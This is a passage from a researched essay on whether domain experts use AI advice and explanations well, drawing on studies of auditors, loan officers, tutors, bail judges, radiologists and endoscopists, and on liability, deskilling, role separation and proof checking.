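The experts also chose what to read, so those who already agreed with the system may have read more. Gregor and Benbasat's review of early research, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, gives a reason to doubt this. It concludes that people need explanations when something looks wrong to them, among other times. If so, the experts who read the most were those with the most doubts, and the explanations overcame those doubts, rightly or wrongly.

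Auditors responded similarly. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate a simulated system's conclusions with three kinds of explanation. A trace listed the steps the system had taken, a justification gave the reasons behind them, and a strategy explanation described the overall plan. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' beliefs most. Ye and Johnson expect the same in other fields where decisions are important and hard to verify, though this also makes bad justifications hard to expose.

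In a later online experiment, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) found that people with more expertise trusted an AI system less. Their paper, *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, concludes that explanations are vital for experts and may be overrated for people with little expertise. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites the experiment as evidence that experts also follow recommendations less often. The expertise reversal effect, which concerns how well people perform rather than how much they trust a tool, would suggest the opposite conclusion about who needs explanations.

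### Loan professionals and accounting students

Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, compared 27 students who had studied accounting with 18 professionals who regularly made commercial loan decisions and had an average of 13 years of relevant experience. Participants used five years of financial statements to rate six aspects of a fictitious loan applicant's financial health from 1 to 10. They did this first alone, then in groups of three with an expert system that gave analyses and explanations but no ratings.

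The researchers had built the system from the reasoning of six senior analysts, and they used the ratings those analysts agreed on as the benchmark. In the table, distance is the sum of the differences between a group's six ratings and the benchmark, so lower is better.

| | Loan professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the benchmark with the system | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Improvement on the members' first ratings | 1.7 | 4.3 |
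| Members' remaining disagreement with their group's ratings | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Usefulness of the system, as rated by users | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The students moved much further towards the benchmark than the professionals did. Nah and Benbasat think this is because experts examine advice more critically and use their knowledge to defend their first opinions. But the system and the benchmark came from the same six analysts, so a group that the system persuaded would score better than a professional who found a real fault in its reasoning.

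One professional objected to a step in the analysis. The system concluded that the company was accepting lower asset turnover (sales relative to assets) in exchange for a higher profit margin. The professional called this "a dangerous conclusion", because the low turnover might simply result from bad management. Explanations are supposed to allow this kind of checking, but in this experiment it could only count as failure to reach the benchmark.

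The professionals' first ratings, made without the system, were no closer to the benchmark than the students' (p = 0.53). Either the benchmark missed something the professionals knew, or 13 years of experience had not made them better at this task than students who had taken the right courses. The study also had only six groups of professionals.

### Professionals who learned the limits of their own judgment

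Explanations can also change what professionals think of themselves. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, professionals chose, case by case, whether to make a prediction themselves or hand it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. Some first saw charts of how each feature, such as an apartment's living space, affected the AI's predictions on average.

In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents estimated the listing prices of four apartments, and an estimate within 10% counted as correct. In the second, in April 2025, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans.

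| | Agents, no charts | Agents, charts | Finance workers, no charts | Finance workers, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy minus actual accuracy | 43.3 points | 29.3 points | 11.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Cases handed to the AI | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Result, including cases handed over | Average error of €335,000 | Average error of €184,000 | 63.2% correct | 66.0% correct |

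Agents without the charts expected to be right 54% of the time but were right 11% of the time. The charts lowered agents' confidence without significantly changing their accuracy or their opinion of the AI. Agents with the charts handed over more apartments and chose better which ones to keep, with a 39% lower average error on those they kept. The finance workers' confidence fell more on loans that people usually misjudge than on loans they usually get right.

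These results support the idea that overconfidence makes experts take too little advice. They also show that explanations can do more than help people catch the AI's errors, since participants made their decisions without seeing its answers. The effect occurred mainly when the charts showed that the AI's reasoning differed from the participant's, which seems to have made people doubt their own approach. This helped because the AI was better at the task. If it had learned a misleading pattern, the same doubt could have led them to hand cases to an AI that performed worse than they did. Neither experiment included novices, so the results do not show whether professionals gain more from such charts than other people do.

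### Background knowledge for lay investors

In Dikmen and Burns's *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022), lay investors took part in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend money to each other online. They relied less on an AI assistant's bad advice when they had background knowledge, but the knowledge did not improve their overall investment performance.

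*A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen's doctoral thesis, appears to describe the same experiment and reports that people with this knowledge did perform better. The thesis lists 60 participants, who had the knowledge on a separate display, built into the assistant, or not at all, so each group would have had about 20 people. With so few, a modest change in the analysis could make an improvement appear or disappear. The finding that participants followed less of the wrong advice is more dependable because both accounts report it.

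### Tutors and lay people judging the same work

The most direct comparison of professionals and lay people outside medicine, with and without AI explanations, comes from teaching. In *AI Knows Best?*, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and credits effort, unlike "good job". After a short training module, everyone judged 20 examples with each of five displays: no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, and the verdict with highlighted phrases, with written reasoning, or with both. GPT-4's verdict was wrong in 4 of the 20 examples for each AI display.

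The table shows how often people's judgments were wrong. The row without AI covers comparable cases for which they saw no verdict.

| Display | Tutors, AI wrong | Lay people, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Lay people, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Verdict alone | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
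| Verdict and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Lay people followed the AI more than tutors did, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the medical findings, but the tutors were not better at telling good advice from bad. When shown only the AI's verdict, tutors agreed with 79.4% of right verdicts and 66.0% of wrong ones, a gap of 13 points, compared with 11 points for lay people. When the AI also gave written reasoning, the gap was 9 points for both groups.

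Written reasoning made people follow more right verdicts and more wrong ones (p = 0.004 for each), and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Compared with the verdict alone, reasoning raised tutors' errors on wrong verdicts by 9 points and lay people's by only 4, partly because lay people were already following most wrong verdicts. The researchers did not report a test of whether reasoning affected the two groups differently. But there is no sign that tutors examined the reasoning more critically than lay people did, and when people saw the verdict with reasoning but no highlighting, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often they followed wrong advice.

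These tutors may not count as experts. Their average age was 22, and without AI they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for lay people who had just learned the rules. The experiment shows how professionals respond when they have credentials but are no more accurate than lay people at the task.

### Judges who override risk scores

Field evidence from courts has an advantage over these experiments because the decisions are real. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees an algorithm's estimate of the risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. The judges received a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest.

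A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate her skill at judging risk, Angelova and colleagues compared her with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again. The researchers would compare them with the 80 defendants the algorithm ranks as safest. If only 12 of that group would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides led to worse outcomes.

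She kept some of those 80 in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

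The better and worse judges had similar years of experience, demographics and politics, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

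This agrees with the medical evidence that people add most when they know something the AI does not, but it suggests that few professionals use such knowledge well. It provides little evidence about the effect of explanations, because every judge received the report listing the factors behind the scores and there was no comparison group without an explanation.

Overrides are harder to call mistakes at sentencing, where judges may have several aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The 2019 version of the paper reports that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, and seemed to use the scores less over time.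 A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth is a reason for mercy. Explaining the risk score would not change her mind, because she does not dispute it.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020, and argues that individual distrust of such tools does not explain this.

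### Lawyers and language models

There is less evidence on how lawyers use AI answers to legal questions. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems* (2026) argues that lawyers and judges are especially prone to over-reliance because they may see AI as efficient, impartial and fast. Its examples include court filings that cite cases ChatGPT invented. Such filings have appeared in several countries and show that some trained lawyers follow wrong advice. They do not show how often this happens, whether lay people would do worse with the same answers, or whether explanations would help either group.

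The filings are still informative because citations are among the easiest explanations to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case exists, and a lawyer can read the judgment to see whether it supports the argument, which a lay person may struggle to do. By Fok and Weld's reasoning about verifiable explanations, lawyers should therefore have a large advantage over lay people in this task. The lawyers who filed invented cases did not use that advantage, which supports the view that questioning the tool matters more than being given an explanation.

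### How soon the truth is known and who takes the blame

In several of these studies, professional experience did not bring greater accuracy. Without the AI's help, the loan professionals and the tutors were no more accurate than novices, and bail judges who beat the algorithm had no more experience than those who did not. One likely reason is poor feedback. The table compares some of these tasks by when a mistake comes to light, whether anyone can check the AI's answer immediately, and who is accountable for the decision.

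| Task | When a mistake comes to light | Can someone check the answer on the spot? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a circuit board | Often within the factory | Yes, against a faultless board | The manufacturer |
| Reading a mammogram | After a biopsy, or when a missed cancer appears | Partly, with more images | The radiologist and hospital |
| Approving a loan | Months or years later, if the lender approved it | No | The lender |
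| Releasing a defendant | Before the trial ends, if the judge released them | No | The judge |
| Citing a case in court | When someone looks it up | Yes | The lawyer |

Feedback on loans and bail is slow and one-sided. A judge may hear when a defendant she released commits a crime, but she never learns whether a defendant she detained would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. A lender sees which loans default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. This feedback can make both more cautious without making them more accurate. The less skilled judges became harsher after an unrelated violent crime, as one might expect from people who see only one kind of mistake.

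Slow feedback also makes it hard to discover which of the AI's answers are wrong. A loan officer can study the application more closely, but nothing in it can settle whether the borrower will repay. Explanations in such fields can show which factors the AI used, and an expert may know that one of them is misleading, but the expert can't use them to verify the answer quickly, as an inspector can with a reference picture.

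Blame can affect how much people rely on advice even when their opinion of it hasn't changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright thinks a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. Fear of blame also influenced the radiologists who felt compelled for legal reasons to follow up on aneurysms they doubted, but it made them more cautious.

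Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. The judges' expertise and the tool stayed the same, so neither can explain the change in their decisions.

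Explanations may also make people feel less responsible. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices online with an AI's help and showed some of them which features lay behind each answer. The more transparent people found the AI, the less often they gave up a right answer for its wrong one. But they also saw the AI as more competent and gave it more of the responsibility, and both beliefs were associated with following more of its errors. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the beliefs, so the evidence that these beliefs caused the extra errors is weaker. A loan officer who has to sign the decision might give the AI less of the responsibility.

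## Whether experts can still catch errors once the AI outperforms them

An expert who makes the final decision improves on the AI alone only if she corrects more of its errors than she introduces by overruling its right answers. That becomes much harder once the AI outperforms her.

### When the expert and the AI disagree

Suppose each case has two possible answers, an AI is right 95% of the time, an expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 76 and both are wrong in 1. They disagree in the other 23, and the expert is right in only 4 of those, or about 17%. She would get 80 cases right by always keeping her own answer and 95 by always taking the AI's. This reverses the earlier example, in which a radiologist could safely overrule a weaker AI.

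The table repeats the calculation for the same expert with other AIs. The last column shows the minimum ratio she needs, between her chance of overruling the AI when it is wrong and her chance of overruling it when it is right, to match what the AI scores on its own.

| AI right in | Disagreements | Expert right in | Share | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 32 | 16 | 50% | 1 |
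| 90 of 100 | 26 | 8 | 31% | 2.25 |
| 95 of 100 | 23 | 4 | 17% | 4.75 |
| 99 of 100 | 20.6 | 0.8 | 4% | 24.75 |

An expert working with the 95% AI scores 94 if she overrules it in 2 of the 4 cases where only she is right and in 3 of the 19 where only the AI is right. That is worse than the AI alone, even though she caught half the errors she was able to catch. With the 99% AI, a single wrong override in 100 cases loses more correct answers than she could gain by catching every error she is able to catch.

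Assuming that the expert's errors are independent of the AI's is generous to her if both find the same cases hard. But suppose that, out of 100 cases, the AI is right in 95 and the expert is right in 80, including all 5 that the AI gets wrong. Even then, she would be right in only 5 of their 25 disagreements, so she needs a way to tell those 5 from the other 20.

### What an expert may know that the AI does not

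An expert who is right 80% of the time overall is surer of some cases than others. By the odds rule for confidence scores, the 95% AI's answer has odds of 19 to 1. If the expert is right 99% of the time when she feels this sure, her own answer has odds of 99 to 1, and she is right in about 84% of such disagreements. She should overrule the AI whenever she is more than 95% sure, if she is right as often as she thinks.

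An expert can be certain that the AI is wrong because of a fact outside the AI's data. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites the American Medical Association's example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A doctor who has seen that morning's results can overrule the system without being the better diagnostician. A doctor can also reject an impossible answer, such as appendicitis in a patient whose appendix has been removed. A specialist may have treated several patients with an unusual form of a disease that was rare in the AI's training data.

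This advantage could shrink as AI systems gain access to more of the patient's record. The AMA raised its example as a concern because a physician may be unable to check which inputs the system used.

There is good evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors differed systematically and tended to cancel out. Adding one AI to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding people to a group of AIs. But pooling diagnoses is much easier than overruling an AI, because a formula can combine them without anyone having to decide whether a confident answer is one of the few the AI got wrong.

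### When the AI alone does best

In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. Still, the radiologists seemed to reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones. By a rough calculation from the published rates, a typical radiologist who read the step-by-step reasoning departed from 2.8 of GPT-4's 4 wrong diagnoses and from 1 to 1.5 of its 16 right ones. If there had been only two possible answers per case, rejecting a wrong diagnosis would have meant choosing the right one, and she would have outscored the model.

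These radiologists had to type a diagnosis, though, so rejecting a wrong one did not improve their score unless they could supply the right one. To finish below GPT-4, they must have supplied it in fewer than about half of the cases where they rejected GPT-4's wrong answer. So besides doubting GPT-4 too little, they often failed to find the right diagnosis when they did doubt it. The quiz format may also have favoured the model, since in practice the radiologists would have had the whole scan and could have phoned a colleague.

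GPT-4 was far from the strongest model by 2026. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage, recommending tests, and managing cases.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. Effect sizes are in standard deviations.

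| Person and AI together, compared with | Effect size | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI's help, but when the AI outperformed people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Explanations, confidence scores and the type of participant did not significantly change this result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should spend less effort on these factors and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

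One set of experiments in the meta-analysis varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

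A simpler possible explanation is that people favour their own opinions. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and favouring her own opinion does little harm if she is a better judge than the AI but a lot if she is worse, even if her sense of when to trust herself is the same in both cases. If this is right, telling people plainly that the AI is better than they are would help, whereas the other explanation calls for a different remedy.

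The results varied widely between experiments, and the experiments tested early AI systems. But the pattern is more worrying for newer systems, because each improvement moves more tasks from the third row of the table to the fourth.

### Whether experts keep the skill

Experts can spot the AI's failures only as long as they can do the task themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 Polish endoscopists, who had an average of 28 years of experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 their four centres introduced a system that detects possible growths in the bowel during the examination, and the doctors used it for some patients but not others.

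In the three months before they began using an AI system, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the system. The fall of 6 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.009, confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Zhou's main concern is that the patients before and after may have differed, because the comparison was not randomized. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised detection. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could explain much of the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in this study.

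*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

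| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it but had no detectable effect on the experienced ones. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's figure of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The less experienced group's result is harder to interpret because some of those doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the group had many more months to improve.

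Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other patients, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) counts against this. In this Japanese study, half of one centre's examination rooms had AI for three years, so its doctors also worked with and without it over the same period. Their detection rate without AI did not decline. Perhaps the Polish result reflects something about those centres or those months, or perhaps doctors adjust after an initial lapse, which three months was too short to show.

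None of these studies measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which is a different skill from finding growths without it. The closest evidence is a randomized trial at Anthropic, described in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did particularly badly on questions that required them to diagnose errors in code. This is a failure to learn something new, so it bears more on beginners than on veterans. But veterans can also forget skills they once had. In a 2018 study that Lenharo describes, accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade no longer knew how to do several routine tasks after it was taken away.

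Some health leaders think such losses of skill matter less than they seem. Tanner quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over 15 or 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The comparison is less reassuring about checking than about treatment, because a surgeon usually knows when a complication has occurred, whereas a wrong diagnosis can look exactly like a right one.

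### The legal risk of overruling the AI

An expert who recognises an error must also be willing to act on it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment behind Bettelheim's November 2026 report on malpractice. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. The table gives the results for the brain bleed case.

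| What the jurors learned | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI had missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI had missed it too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with a correct AI. A radiologist who misses a finding is therefore most likely to be held liable if she overruled an AI that caught it, and least likely if the AI missed it too.

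Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by the same team, in which all 282 participants read that the AI had flagged a scan and the radiologist had wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she had read the scan once, after the AI, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan both before and after the AI does may protect doctors legally, whether or not it improves their accuracy. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes more time.

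Mock jurors who read a short summary may not behave like a real jury that has heard the evidence. In every summary the radiologist had missed something, so the jurors never read about false alarms that a radiologist had rightly overruled. An AI can be right about most scans and still be wrong about most of its alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that, for scans with and without a bleed alike, the AI from the first example is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 80%. The AI flags 19 of the bleeds and also 49 healthy scans. The radiologist overrules about 43 of these 68 alarms, and she is right to do so in 39. Because bleeds are rare, she is right much more often when she overrules an alarm than in disagreements overall, where she is right only 17% of the time. A jury would hear only about the other 4 alarms she overruled, where she missed a bleed.

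A jury that knew how many of the AI's alarms are false could judge the radiologist more fairly, and Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the system's errors. If jurors lack that data, she has a reason to order another scan for every alarm. That catches the 4 bleeds but adds 39 needless scans, a tradeoff that may be worthwhile for brain bleeds but not for conditions that are less dangerous or harder to test for.

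The law can also hold doctors responsible for errors they had little chance of catching. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended. It wants hospitals, insurers or vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.

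### Giving people and AI separate jobs

If experts often make a better AI worse, one response is to stop asking them to check each answer. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) sets out a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research. They argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, and that a clear division of labour would spare them the choice. They describe three ways to divide it:

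- The AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist interprets the images first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is.

A hospital could combine these workflows. For example, a trauma centre might have the AI read chest X-rays first overnight and have the doctor read first when teaching residents. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes before hospitals adopt these workflows widely.

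The third arrangement would change which errors occur as well as how many. The table uses the same 1,000 scans. In the last row, the AI clears every scan it classifies as normal, and the radiologist judges the 68 it flags exactly as she would have without the AI.

| Who decides | Bleeds missed, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4 | 196 |
| AI alone | 1 | 49 |
| AI clears normal scans, radiologist decides the rest | 4.8 | 9.8 |

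Dividing the work produces by far the fewest errors, but it misses the most bleeds, because the AI and the radiologist must both catch a bleed for it to be detected. A radiologist who knows that the AI flagged a scan should look harder and miss fewer bleeds than this. Still, a hospital that measured only overall accuracy would choose the arrangement that misses the most bleeds.

Another objection to role separation, from the Max Planck analysis, is that if people and AI make different errors, giving each case to only one of them loses the benefit of combining their judgments. Role separation is most attractive where nobody can combine those judgments well, as with the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment who double-counted the AI's evidence. There is very little direct evidence for or against role separation. Only 3 of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided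 a task in advance. In those 3, people and AI together did somewhat better than the better of the two alone (an effect size of 0.22), but the result could easily be due to chance.

Separating the AI's tasks from the radiologist's could also make the AI's errors harder to find. If the AI leaves something out of the patient's history, the radiologist may take the history as complete and have no reason to check the records. If the AI clears the normal scans, she sees fewer healthy brains, and seeing them is part of how she learned to recognise abnormal ones. The doctor-first model would preserve this practice, but the radiologist would then interpret scans even on tasks where the AI is better.

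### Mathematical proofs and other answers

In mathematics, people can check AI answers that they could not have found. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that a kind of square grid was close to the best possible arrangement, and in such grids the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this belief with an infinite family of arrangements. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), these arrangements have at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε greater than 0, however large *n* becomes.

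Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, told Scientific American that AIs can keep working on difficult problems for longer without being overwhelmed. The proof was presumably easier for specialists to follow because the model used known methods, although their use on this problem seems to have been new.

None of the checkers had to estimate how reliable the model was or weigh its answer against their own. A proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, and a reader can test each step separately. One invalid step invalidates the proof, even if the AI is right 99% of the time, so the disagreement calculation doesn't apply. A proof checker, a program that tests every step against formal rules, can do this without any mathematical judgment, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement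 matches the intended claim.

According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI did not publish the model's original output. It released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning and a proof that mathematicians had rewritten. The rewriting makes it harder to learn how the model thinks, but readers can still check whether Erdős was wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's point that an explanation can be useful for checking without being faithful to the AI's workings. The checkers also learned from the work, and Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and colleagues went on to use similar techniques on another open problem, the sum-product conjecture.

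Experts can check some professional work directly. An accountant can recompute a tax bill, a pharmacist can compare a dose with the published limit, and a lawyer can look up a case. Software is a partial example, since tests show only that a program does what the tests check. The employee model in Ma and colleagues' experiment was worthless even though it ran properly and had a reported accuracy of 90%.

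A diagnosis is different, because its reasons support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Every step of GPT-4's reasoning about the woman with the blind eye could be true and the tumour could still be something other than melanoma. A doctor can often find out with fresh evidence, such as a biopsy or a second scan, no matter how much better than her the AI is. But she can do this for only a limited number of patients. In the example of 1,000 scans, she could order further tests for the 68 patients whom the AI flagged. The bleed it missed is among the 932 it cleared, and checking all of those would mean redoing the AI's work.

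Experts cannot test a loan or bail decision on the day it is made, and even afterwards they may not agree on what the right criminal sentence or sepsis dose was.
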